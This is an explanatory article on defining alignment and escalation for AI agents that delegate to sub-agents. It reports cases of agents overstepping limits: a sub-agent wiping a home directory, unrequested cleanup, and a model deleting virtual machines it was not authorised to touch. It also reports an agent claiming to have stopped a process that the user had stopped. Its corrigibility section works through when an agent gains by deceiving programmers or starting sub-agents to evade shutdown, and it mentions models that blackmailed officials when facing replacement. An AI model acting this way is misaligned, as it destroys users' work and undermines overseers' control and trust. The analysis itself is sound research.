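# Defining alignment for AI systems that delegate, and deciding when they should ask a human

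## What it means for AI agents to delegate and to ask a human

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or move money as well as write answers. Many agents now also delegate, which means they split a job into parts, start other agents to do the parts, and put the results together. The person who wanted the job done did not choose those other agents or write their instructions, and usually does not watch them work. Researchers have mostly treated alignment, the match between what an AI system does and what the people it works for want, as a property of one model serving one person. There are several candidate definitions for a group of agents that delegate to each other, but no agreed one. There is also no standard rule for when such a group should stop and ask a human a question.

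### The file deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The largest, Sol, has an "ultra" mode in which it can delegate work to "various submodels", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A day later, the investor Matt Shumer was running Sol in that mode inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex when he lost most of the files in a Mac's home directory, the folder that holds nearly everything a user keeps on the machine. According to his report, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent with a reviewing role misread `$HOME` during a cleanup task. The command line replaces `$HOME` with the location of the home directory, and the agent ran a command that permanently deletes a folder and everything inside it. According to the database, Shumer stopped the process, but the agent claimed to have noticed and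 stopped it in a message that 鹭羽 (2026) quotes in Chinese in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*. By then, much of the disk's contents had been deleted.

Shumer was the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The *lead agent* receives the principal's request, divides it and assigns the parts. The reviewer was a *sub-agent*, an agent that receives its task from another agent. A *hand-off* is the passing of a task, with its instructions, from one agent to another, and a *delegation chain* is the sequence of hand-offs from the principal to the agent that finally acts. The principal grants a *mandate*, which consists of the goal and the limits on how the agents may pursue it. Shumer's mandate covered some cleaning up, but it could not sensibly be read as covering the home directory. *Escalation* means passing a decision or question up to a human, or to another party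 with more authority or knowledge. (Security engineers also use the word to mean gaining extra privileges.) Neither the database's record nor the agent's message mentions any escalation before the command ran.

OpenAI's own account partly supports Shumer's story. On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, published findings on "a handful of reports" in a statement reproduced by the developer Simon Willison (2026). The deletions happened most often when users had enabled full access and were running Codex without a sandbox (a walled-off area that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine) and without auto review, a check that rejects high-risk actions. The model would try to redefine `$HOME` to point to a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by "honest mistake". That fits Shumer's story, and Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting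 Files, Production Data*, notes that Shumer acknowledged using full access. But Sottiaux did not mention Shumer or sub-agents, so the part of the story about delegation rests on Shumer's report.

A less famous case from the same week is a clearer example of a bad hand-off. According to Ticong, the developer Joey Kudish said that Sol finished the requested task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for. It gave a sub-agent a wrong or incomplete path, and the sub-agent started deleting files from the home directory, though Kudish had backups. The lead agent exceeded its mandate by starting the cleanup, and the sub-agent then did damage by following its instructions. A third developer, Bruno Lemos, lost the contents of a live database when Sol ran destructive tests against it, but that report doesn't mention a sub-agent.

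A hand-off could go wrong around a shorthand like `$HOME`, because each running program has its own value for it. Suppose one agent points `$HOME` at a scratch folder, and a second agent, working in a program that never received the change, is told to delete `$HOME`. For the second agent, `$HOME` still refers to the user's real files. Whether this happened to Shumer is unknown. OpenAI promised a detailed post-mortem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), and had patched the flaw by 20 August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). The problem is not limited to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an Anthropic model that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup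 and wiped it.

OpenAI had seen the underlying tendency before release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a case from internal use. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost, and stopped after the user objected. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to assuming that actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though OpenAI calls the absolute rates low.

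### A running example: the vendor payments

A deleted folder is a vivid example, but a payment run is better for calculations because it has amounts, a deadline and a person whose job is to approve it.

A finance manager asks a lead agent to check the month's vendor payments and prepare a batch for Friday, with nothing paid before the manager approves. The lead agent uses two sub-agents. A checking agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record. A batch agent takes the invoices that pass this check and assembles them into a payment file in the company's banking system. The manager is the principal. The mandate has a goal (an accurate batch, ready by Friday) and a limit (no payments before approval). Paying is therefore a *reserved action*, one that the agents may not take until the principal explicitly approves it.

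Suppose one of 120 invoices, for $48,000, is in the name of a long-standing supplier but lists a new bank account. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice. The manager didn't say what to do in this case, so the checking agent has to let the invoice through, hold it back, or raise it with someone. Meanwhile, the lead agent tells the batch agent to "prepare and submit Friday's vendor batch." In some banking systems "submit" means sending a batch to a manager for approval, and in others it releases the money. The lead agent may have meant the first, but its instruction leaves out the manager's one firm limit, and the batch agent has no way of knowing about it.

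### The principal-agent problem, and what AI changes

Economists call it the principal-agent problem when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has different aims and knows or does things the principal cannot see. Someone selling a house, for example, wants the highest price. The estate agent gets only a small percentage of any increase but does all the extra work of waiting for it, so would often rather close quickly, and the seller cannot easily tell whether an offer was the best available. The problem requires both conditions, because an agent who wanted exactly what the seller wanted would have no reason to mislead, and a seller who could see everything could simply require the right effort in the contract. The usual remedies are therefore to tie the agent's pay to results, monitor the work, or keep the important decisions for oneself.

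Only some of this carries over to AI agents. OpenAI attributes the deletions to a mistake about which folder was which, so its explanation involves no conflict of aims. The information gap also tends to be reversed. An estate agent knows more about the sale than the seller does, whereas a sub-agent at the end of a delegation chain may know less about what the principal wants than anyone else involved, even though it is the one that runs the delete command.

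AI models are also easy to copy, so a lead agent can start another copy of the same model as a reviewer. The copy has different instructions but much the same judgement and many of the same blind spots, so its review is less independent than a second accountant's check of the first one's work. In Shumer's account, the reviewer did the deleting.

A lead agent typically writes new instructions for its sub-agents, and they won't know about any limit it leaves out. The tone of the instructions may matter too. OpenAI observed that Sol's overreach could become more pronounced under system prompts (a model's standing instructions) that stress persistence. Telling a sub-agent to keep going until the job is finished might therefore make it more reckless, though this is an inference from OpenAI's remark, which was about system prompts in general.

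Finally, agents run in parallel. Suppose the manager lets any agent pay invoices of up to 5,000 dollars without asking. Twenty copies, each paying one invoice within that limit, can release 100,000 dollars before the manager has opened the first notification. A human office has the same weakness in principle, but it rarely adds that many clerks within a minute.

Formal models of delegation use some terms from economics and game theory. *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. *Expected value* is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if paying the suspicious invoice without asking gains 500 dollars in 95 cases out of 100 and loses 48,000 in the other five, its expected value is 0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 48,000, a loss of 1,925 dollars. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party could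 do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. For example, if the lead agent ignores its sub-agents' doubts, a sub-agent gains nothing by reporting them, and if sub-agents never report anything useful, the lead agent loses nothing by ignoring them.

### What the system should want, what it may do, and when it must ask

Discussions of agent safety often conflate three questions: which outcomes the system's behaviour should favour (aims), which actions the principal has allowed (authority), and when the system must stop and ask a person (escalation).

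An agent with the right aims still needs to ask a human when it lacks a fact. A lead agent that cares about exactly what the finance manager cares about still does not know whether the manager phoned the supplier yesterday and confirmed the new account. Limits on authority are not enough either, because a system could stay within them, pay nobody, and hand over a batch full of wrong amounts. Constant asking is also not a safe fallback, since a manager who receives 120 questions about 120 invoices might as well have done the job alone. OpenAI counts needless asking as a fault too. One of the environments in the system card tests for agents that seek permission as a way of avoiding the task, when the task is already clear and no policy calls for confirmation.

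People also confuse authority with access. Full access to a computer determines what an AI agent *can* do, but it doesn't authorise the agent to do all of it, just as a key to the safe doesn't entitle a clerk to the money. Several commenters on Slashdot held that anyone who gives an agent full access has only themselves to blame when it deletes something. That is sound practical advice about backups and sandboxes, but it is wrong about what the agent was allowed to do. An agent can usually do much more than its principal has plainly authorised, and someone has to decide how to treat the actions in between. Sol, by OpenAI's description, tended to treat silence as permission. The user in the virtual-machine case had named three machines and would surely have preferred the agent to ask rather than guess.

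A real permission scheme helps to separate authority from escalation. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, in a version that predates GPT-5.6, describes a preset in which the agent may read files, make edits and run commands in its working directory without asking. It must ask before editing files elsewhere or running commands that need the network. Calls to connected outside tools always require approval if the tool's label marks the action as destructive. These rules are sensible and a computer can enforce them, but they depend on where a file is and how a tool's maker has labelled it, which are only proxies for whether the principal would object. It appears that the agent could delete the only copy of a file in the working directory without asking, and that the rule about destructive actions would not cover a payment tool without the label.

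### Why testing one model does not settle the matter

OpenAI tested for relevant behaviour before releasing GPT-5.6. One evaluation measured whether a model could finish a task without overwriting changes and data that the testers had planted in its way. Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and both scored 0.44 on avoiding overwrites while also finishing the task correctly. Another evaluation measured whether a model asked the user for confirmation while operating a computer. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for general confirmations.

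Even if the 0.98 is accurate, it is evidence only about how a model behaves when it faces a payment and has a policy telling it to confirm. In the vendor payments example, it doesn't show whether the lead agent would pass the manager's limit on to the batch agent, or whether the batch agent would treat the lead agent's word that the batch is approved as the manager's approval. If the checking agent asks about the new bank account, its question goes first to the lead agent, which may answer without consulting the manager. The money could therefore leave on Friday without anyone's approval, even if every agent in the chain came from a model with an excellent score.

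Small error rates also add up across hand-offs. Suppose a lead agent includes the limit "nothing paid before approval" in 98% of the instructions it writes for sub-agents. With one sub-agent, the limit is lost in 2% of runs. With twenty sub-agents and independent errors, at least one works without the limit in about a third of runs (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Real errors would not be independent, because the same model writes all twenty instructions. Failures should therefore occur in fewer than a third of runs, but each is likely to affect many sub-agents at once, perhaps including the one assigned to check the others. Single-model scores don't capture these failures, so measuring them requires running the whole chain, as the MasDrift benchmark does to test whether a principal's limits survive delegation.

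The difference can also work in the system's favour. Auto review, the check that was off in most of the deletions OpenAI investigated, is meant to reject dangerous commands from any agent. Likewise, if the company's bank releases money only after someone enters a code sent to the manager's phone, the batch agent cannot pay the supplier on its own, even if a careless hand-off left out the limit.

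## Choosing what it means for the whole system to be aligned

When the bank's code check stops a badly instructed batch agent from paying early, one agent has gone wrong but the system as a whole hasn't. Whether anything is misaligned depends on whether "aligned" describes the agent or the system. Critch and Krueger (2020) pointed out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that, with several AI systems, it is unclear whether "alignment" should mean that each one is aligned with its own stakeholder or that the composite system is.

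Critch and Krueger prefer to talk about delegation, and they label each case by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems. One person using one system is single/single delegation, one person using several is single/multi, several people using one is multi/single, and several people using several is multi/multi. The vendor payments are single/multi because one manager uses three agents. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if its members agree well enough, though Critch and Krueger leave open how much agreement is enough. In this section the manager is the only principal. If the finance director wanted the supplier paid today and the manager wanted to wait, the case would become multi/multi and need the tools of the next section.

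Alignment for such a system could be defined in four ways. It could mean that every agent obeys whoever gave it its task, or that every agent serves the original principal. It could also mean that the system acts like a single agent with the principal's goals, or that it stays within the principal's mandate. The same payment run can count as aligned under one definition and misaligned under another.

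### Obeying whoever gave the task

The simplest definition looks at one hand-off at a time. A system is aligned if every agent does what its immediate delegator asked.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) come close to formalising this in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. In their model, a "principal agent" splits up a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents, and combines their outputs. The lead agent is therefore the principal, whereas in ordinary usage the principal would be the finance manager. Rauba et al. define *agency loss* as the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does.

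They argue that a lead agent and its sub-agents can meet both conditions of the principal-agent problem, hidden knowledge and conflicting goals. They give good reasons to expect hidden knowledge, since each agent works from its own limited context and nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its internal computations. They answer the objection that a lead agent could just monitor everything by saying that if monitoring took no resources, there would be little reason to delegate. For conflicting goals, they cite experiments in which models facing replacement blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. The vendor payments can go wrong without such a conflict, because one badly written instruction is enough.

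They favour changing the incentives. In their example, a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. The miner shirks on a fixed wage, and the owner expects to make $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the miner, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433. It is less clear what would serve as the bonus for a sub-agent, and Rauba and colleagues concede that contracts are ill-defined for language models.

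A worse problem arises if the lead agent sets the incentives. Suppose it has lost track of the approval rule and tells the batch agent to release Friday's payments, and the batch agent obeys. The agency loss at that hand-off is zero because the lead agent got exactly what it intended. But the money has gone out without the manager's approval, and a bonus for obedience would have made that more likely.

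Rauba and colleagues also apply their framework to a human delegating to a model, so an engineer could analyse the hand-off from the manager to the lead agent separately and find the fault there. The definition is useful for tracing where a chain of delegation failed, because it needs only the instruction and the resulting action at each hand-off, but it is a poor definition of success for the whole chain.

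### Serving the original principal

The obvious fix is a second definition, under which a system is aligned if every agent serves the principal, the person at the top, whatever its delegator says. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal from the delegator, who assigns a task, and notes that they may be different parties in a delegation chain.

"Serves" could refer to an agent's goals or to its actions. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes the two and observes that people usually describe alignment in terms of goals, although the principal ultimately cares about what the agent does. A batch agent that shares all the manager's goals may still release the money if nobody has told it about the approval rule.

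Requiring the right action means the batch agent has to compare each order with its own idea of what the manager wants, which it can't do reliably. Suppose 2% of the lead agent's instructions go against the manager's wishes, and the batch agent spots 90% of these but also objects to 10% of the sound ones because it can't see the facts that justify them. Out of 1,000 instructions, it blocks 18 of the 20 bad ones and 98 of the 980 good ones, so about 84% of its refusals are mistakes. It could ask the manager each time instead of refusing, but then the manager gets 116 questions, 98 of them needless.

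Sending the manager's original message with every hand-off would help, but it wouldn't convey anything the manager never wrote down. A sub-agent that rightly aims to serve the principal can still do harm through ignorance.

### Keeping sub-agents correctable

A more modest requirement is that the principal can always stop or correct every agent in the chain. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it as it creates new subsystems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

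An agent that maximises some goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, so by default it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues studied this in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on its ordinary goal unless they press the button, in which case it gets a fixed reward for shutting down.

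If the shutdown reward is too small, the agent has an incentive to prevent shutdown, and if it is too large, the agent has an incentive to cause it. Suppose the agent's normal first action is worth 100 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. Deceiving the programmers cuts that chance to 10% but lowers the value without a press to 90. With a shutdown reward of *c*, acting normally has an expected value of 50 + 0.5*c*, and deceiving them has 81 + 0.1*c*, so the agent does better by deceiving them whenever *c* is below 77.5. Now suppose the agent can instead raise the chance of a press to 90%, perhaps by alarming the programmers, and this also lowers the value without a press to 90. The agent does better by raising the chance whenever *c* is above 102.5. Soares and colleagues suggest setting the reward equal to the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button,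 which is 100 here and removes both incentives.

This does not constrain sub-agents. In the simple version of the model, the shutdown reward depends only on the agent's own last action. The agent could start several sub-agents that ignore the button, shut itself down when told to, and collect the full reward while the sub-agents keep running. Soares and colleagues therefore list the obedience of sub-agents as a separate requirement, and in 2015 they knew of no scheme that met all their requirements. Nayebi (2026) restates the sub-agent requirement as "corrigible progeny". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes little progress since 2015 in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

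In the payments example, suppose the manager cancels the run on Thursday night. The lead agent stops at once, but the batch agent keeps going because it is a separate process with its own login to the banking system. This can happen without any agent resisting shutdown. An engineer can fix it from outside the agents by making the stop command end every process and cancel every login. Soares and colleagues hoped for more, namely agents with no incentive to resist, but this fix would protect the company on Friday. It seems sensible to require a stop command that works on the whole system, whichever definition one adopts. That requirement can't be the whole definition, because a perfectly correctable system can still pay the wrong supplier before anyone thinks to stop it.

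### Treating the system as one agent

People often say that a company wants something, and they could say the same of a team of AI agents. Under the third definition, the system is aligned if it makes sense to treat it as a single agent and that agent has the principal's goals.

Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that there is no good mathematics for agents made of other agents, such as corporations and their departments or states and their citizens. He co-founded a research group that works on complex systems composed of humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). He counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour, a test he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A corporation probably passes this test, and a crowd in a shopping centre probably fails it.

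Kulveit wants a theory that meets three conditions. First, it should represent the whole and the parts as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails the first condition because a contract is not an agent. Second, the theory should be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. Third, its objects should represent intentions in some way. He thinks Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, an existing formalism, go roughly in this direction but suit actions better than beliefs or goals. He is more hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience meant to express everything as something like beliefs. He takes game theory as his model, since it gave a single mathematical form to ideas about conflict and cooperation that had been scattered across warfare,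 gambling and board games.

One commenter on the post argues that treating even a human mind as a set of smaller agents is not very useful, and expects the first artificial general intelligences to have separate components that are not much like agents either. Kulveit disagrees and expects such a system to be composite in much the way a human mind is. The objection seems stronger for parts inside one model than for the vendor payments, where each sub-agent has its own instructions and tools and makes its own choices. Even there it partly applies, because a batch agent that only copies approved rows into a file is easier to understand as software than as something with goals.

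Another commenter suggested that the key question might just be whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit answered that by the "top" layer he means the whole, which needn't be more powerful than its parts. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, has some agency of its own, but little compared with its members. In the payments example, the higher-level agent would be the entire system. The lead agent is only one part of it, so aligning that agent would not guarantee that the whole system is aligned.

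A further response gives a toy model in which each of two agents can have a goal even though the pair has none. The model counts a decision as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best one. Each agent chooses heads, tails or a coin flip. If both flip, each agent's decision is intentional, because flipping is the best choice for an agent that expects the other to exploit any fixed choice. The pair's joint decision is not intentional, because two flips spread the result evenly over four outcomes, and no goal could make an even spread better than picking the best of the four.

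Even with a good theory, the definition would have trouble accounting for limits on what the system may do. Suppose the system pays all 120 invoices on Friday, correctly and on time but without approval, and the supplier with the new bank account is genuine. An observer who infers goals from results would say that the system wanted to pay the company's suppliers accurately, as the manager did. But the manager had also not allowed the system to take a particular action, and the results don't show that limit. Whether the system counts as aligned may also depend on how the observer models it. *a phylogeny of agents* gives the example of a fully automated firm, which an observer could describe as a market, a predictive system or a maximiser of some utility function, and which could count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

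Critch and Krueger had already warned against this shortcut. They count AI systems as separate when each has fast internal connections and much slower links to the others. They argue that calling such a collection one agent hides the work of dividing responsibilities and balancing each unit's autonomy against the functioning of the group. In the payments example, the approval rule is likely to get lost in that work.

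### Staying within the mandate

The fourth definition starts from what the principal authorised. Ferreira defines the mandate as a record that the principal creates and can revoke. It sets the goal and its limits, along with a scope, a duration and a tolerance for risk. To act on the mandate, the agent has to translate it into intentions, rules and priorities. "Take care of my travel", for example, might become a standing intention to book trips, rules that cap spending and ban unconfirmed bookings, and a preference for punctuality. Ferreira regards this translation as one of the first places where delegation can fail.

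Ferreira's version of agency loss compares two values, both judged from the mandate's point of view:

agency loss = value of the best permitted action − value of the action the agent chose

The invoice with the new bank account again has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, and paying it gains $500 if it is genuine or loses $48,000 if it is not. Asking the manager costs $20 of time and settles whether it is genuine, so asking has an expected value of 0.95 × 500 − 20, or $455. Quietly leaving the invoice out costs $200 in late fees. Passing it along without comment to a manager who approves batches unread has an expected value of −$1,925. If those are the permitted options, asking has an agency loss of zero, leaving the invoice out has a loss of $655, and passing it along has a loss of $2,380.

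This calculation leaves out releasing the money without approval, because the agent has no authority to do that. Ferreira scores such violations separately, so a forbidden payment earns no credit even if it turns out well. He also requires agents to prefer the action that changes the least among those that do the job adequately. The cleanup that Sol began after finishing Joey Kudish's task would therefore have counted against it even if no files had been lost.

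Ferreira adds that authority can shrink but not grow as it is delegated along a chain, a rule also known as *attenuation*. Everything a sub-agent is permitted to do must lie within what its delegator granted. This condition alone wouldn't catch the lead agent that wrongly tells the batch agent to release the money, because the batch agent would be acting within its grant. A second condition does, by allowing an action only if it respects the hard limits of every relevant party, including the principal. Somebody still has to make sure that the manager's limit is available where the system checks the batch agent's permissions, and the practical rules for that come later.

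Ferreira's framework is purely theoretical and leaves several things undefined, the most basic being where the values come from. In a test, the designers can supply them, but in real use the only sources are the recorded mandate and the principal's corrections. Ferreira leaves open how to elicit a mandate that loses little of what the principal wants, and how to measure that loss before the agent's behaviour reveals it.

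The formula also suffers from hindsight, because it uses the evaluator's knowledge, which may be better than the agent's. If the evaluator knows that the supplier really did change banks, passing the invoice along is worth $500 and asking is worth $480. The formula then assigns a $20 loss to an agent that sensibly asked and no loss to one that recklessly passed the invoice along. Averaging over many invoices, some of them fraudulent, would correct this, but a verdict on a single case could be misleading. Ferreira says that an agent can fail through incomplete evidence while staying within its mandate, yet the formula doesn't separate such failures from misalignment.

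The penalty for violations is also adjustable. Ferreira multiplies an agent's capability score by exp(−β × total severity), where β sets how strict the evaluator is. Two violations of severity 0.5 cut the score by 63% if β is 1, but by only about 10% if β is 0.1. Breaking a limit marked as inviolable reduces the score to zero. The theory doesn't fix β or the severity scale, so two evaluators with the same log could disagree about whether the agent did well.

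Finally, the formula applies to one agent's choice at one moment. Ferreira acknowledges that a system can depart from its mandate even when every individual action looks permissible, and counts coordination failures as a source of agency loss. But Ferreira gives no formula for the loss of a whole system. Whether the twenty copies that together release $100,000 have broken the mandate depends on whether the manager meant $5,000 per agent or $5,000 in total. Ferreira also leaves open how to guarantee limits along a whole chain that changes while it runs, and how to settle conflicts between principals' preferences.

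The mandate is still the most useful of the four definitions for someone who has to build the payment system now. A builder can write down "no payment before approval" and check it against a log without deciding what the agents want or whether they together count as one agent. In cases the mandate doesn't cover, agents should try to serve the principal and be somewhat wary of their own guesses about what the principal wants.

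| Definition of an aligned system | What checking it requires | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent obeys its immediate delegator | The instruction and the resulting action at each hand-off | The lead agent drops the approval rule, and the batch agent faithfully releases the money |
| Every agent serves the original principal | The principal's wishes, and what each agent knew when it acted | The batch agent second-guesses every order, and blocks 98 sound instructions to stop 18 bad ones |
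| The system acts as one agent with the principal's goals | An agreed method for inferring a group's goals, which doesn't yet exist | The system pays all 120 invoices correctly and on time, but without approval |
| The system stays within its mandate, with little agency loss | A record of the mandate, a log of actions, and a value for each permitted action | Twenty agents each pay $5,000, within their individual limits, and together release $100,000 |

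## Measuring alignment when there are several principals and agents

Each mandate comes from one principal, but several people in a company may be entitled to grant one. Suppose the finance director also has an agent and wants the $48,000 supplier paid today because a delivery depends on it. The manager wants to wait until somebody has confirmed the new bank account. Even if both agents stay within their mandates and serve their principals faithfully, one principal will be disappointed. The result could be worse if one agent keeps adding the invoice to the batch and the other keeps removing it, because Friday may then pass without any supplier being paid.

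*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates problems of control, which are failures between a principal and that principal's own agent, from problems of cooperation, which are failures among the agents. Either kind can arise because the parties want different things (alignment) or because they are bad at getting what they want (capability), so there are four things to measure.

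### Two games over the same actions

In game theory, a game specifies the players, the actions open to each, and each player's utility in every outcome, where an outcome is one combination of everybody's actions. A delegation game pairs each principal with its own agent, and only the agents act. Their actions determine two utilities for each pair, one for what the agent pursues and one for what its principal cares about. The agents' utilities make up the *agents' game* and the principals' utilities make up the *principals' game*.

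*Welfare* here means the average utility of a group. The main quantity is the principals' loss, which is the best welfare any outcome could have given them minus the welfare they actually get.

In the main example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). A car gets a payoff of 6 from A and 2 from B, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or by 2 on B. In the original version, the passengers have their own preferences. To isolate the problem between the cars, suppose instead that each passenger has the same payoffs as their car.

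| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Payoffs to the cars | Passengers' payoffs in the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| A | B | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| B | A | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| B | B | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

Each car does better on road A, whatever the other car does. Its passenger gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other car takes B. So both cars take A, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had taken different roads, the passengers would have averaged 4. Each car did exactly what its passenger would have done at the wheel, but the passengers still lost a quarter of the available welfare.

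Neither car will take the beachfront, because its passenger would drop from 3 to 2. If the cars tossed a coin for the autobahn and kept to the result, each passenger could expect 4, but they have no way to make and keep that deal.

### The four measures

Utilities have no natural scale. Multiplying all of a car's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, leaves its preferences as they were, so comparing raw numbers would be meaningless. Sourbut and colleagues therefore normalise first:

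normalised utility = (*u* − *c*) ÷ size of (*u* − *c*)

In their experiments, *c* is the average payoff over all outcomes, and the size is the square root of the sum of squares. Car 1's payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0 average 2.75. Subtracting that leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75, which have a size of about 4.33, and dividing by 4.33 gives the normalised version. (A player who is indifferent between all outcomes gets zero throughout.)

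*Individual alignment* compares an agent with its own principal:

IA = 1 − ½ × distance between their normalised utilities

IA equals 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. With the averages and squares above, the distance is √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of payoffs. An agent whose preferences are uncorrelated with its principal's therefore scores about 0.29 rather than 0.5. In the original version of the example, where the first passenger likes the beachfront, the correlation between the passenger's payoffs and the car's is −0.16, so IA is 0.24. Sourbut and colleagues give the same pair a score of 1/3 because their worked example uses a different measure of size, which yields cleaner numbers. Anyone who writes "alignment must exceed 0.9" into a specification would have to say which version they mean.

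*Individual capability* measures how well an agent does by its own lights, given what the others did:

IC = (utility obtained − worst available) ÷ (best available − worst available)

When the other car is on A, a car can get a utility of 3 or 2. It gets 3, so its IC is 1. IC is calculated from the agent's own utility, so an agent that skilfully pursues something its principal hates also scores 1.

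*Collective alignment* compares each agent with an imaginary one that wants the highest total for everybody:

CA = 1 − weighted average distance between each agent's normalised utility and the imaginary agent's

The weights are the sizes from the normalisation, so agents with stronger preferences count for more. The imaginary agent's utility is the sum of everyone's centred payoffs divided by the sum of their sizes. For the two cars, each distance is about 0.65 and CA is about 0.35. Sourbut and colleagues apply the same formula to the principals to measure how much their interests conflict.

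*Collective capability* measures how much of the gain from cooperating the agents manage to capture:

CC = (*W* − *W*err) ÷ (*W*max − *W*eq)

*W* is the welfare the agents can be relied on to reach. *W*max is the highest welfare of any outcome, *W*eq is the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *W*err is the lowest welfare that can result when each agent makes mistakes of the size its IC allows. For the cars, *W*eq and *W*err are both 3 and *W*max is 4. Two cars on A score 0, and two cars that reliably split up score 1. The score is the same whether they split up by talking, by a binding promise or by a traffic rule.

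So the cars score 1 for individual alignment, 1 for individual capability, 0.35 for collective alignment and 0 for collective capability. An engineer who saw only the congestion might retrain each car to be better aligned with its passenger, which would achieve nothing because individual alignment is already 1.

Sourbut and colleagues set five requirements for the measures. Any combination of the four scores should be possible, so that no measure duplicates another. A perfect alignment score should mean identical preferences, and a zero for individual alignment should mean opposite ones. If a group's preferences are identical, everyone should be able to have their favourite outcome at once. Rewriting the utilities without changing anyone's preferences or the group's ranking of outcomes should not change the scores. Fully capable agents should reach the best welfare for themselves, which should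 also be the best for their principals if each agent is perfectly aligned. The requirement about principals' welfare needs an extra condition on how much weight each principal gets.

### How badly things can go with near-perfect scores

In the car example, the passengers lose a quarter of what they could have had. Lemma 2 shows that principals can lose almost the entire range between the best and worst outcomes they could imagine, even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable, and the game has only one equilibrium.

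The proof uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can each cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 0.99 if they cooperate and 0.01 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does slightly better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, and their principals each get 0.01 instead of 0.99. Moving 0.99 closer to 1 and 0.01 closer to 0 can make the loss arbitrarily close to total.

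Agents whose interests nearly coincide can fail in the same way. Lemma 4 uses the Traveller's Dilemma, where two people each name a sum of money, both receive roughly the lower of the two, and the lower bidder gets a small bonus at the other's expense. Each wants to undercut the other by one step, so both end up at the lowest possible bid. As the number of possible bids grows, both collective alignment and the share of welfare lost approach 1.

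Ordinary training can produce agents like this. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers unintentionally produce greedy agents when they train each one by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results) on its own objective alone. Advantage Alignment, a training method that accounts for the other agents' learning, produced agents that cooperated and punished greedy partners. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this method raises collective capability without changing whom each agent serves.

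Lemma 5 shows that in some games whose only equilibrium gives everyone their ideal outcome, agents that are each only slightly less than perfect can end up with almost nothing. Suppose two agents keep a joint ledger, and each can use a new format, use the old one, or do nothing. If both use the new format, each earns $10,000. An agent that uses the new format alone earns $100. If both use the old one, each earns $95, and every other choice earns nothing. When both use the old format, each gets $95 of the $100 it could get by switching alone, so each has an individual capability of 0.95. Together they miss out on $19,810, a loss that scoring either agent separately would not reveal.

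### The bound on the principals' loss

Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on what the principals can lose. For *n* principals:

principals' loss ≤ (4*K* ÷ *n*) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r* × [(*W*eq − *W*err) + (1 − CC)(*W*max − *W*eq)] + *R*

The first term is the loss from agents whose preferences differ from their principals'. It weights each principal's misalignment by m̂ᵢ, the size of that principal's preferences, so a badly aligned agent does more damage when its principal has a lot at stake. *K* converts a distance between two utility functions into the largest gap between them on any single outcome. For the measure of size used above, *K* is 1.

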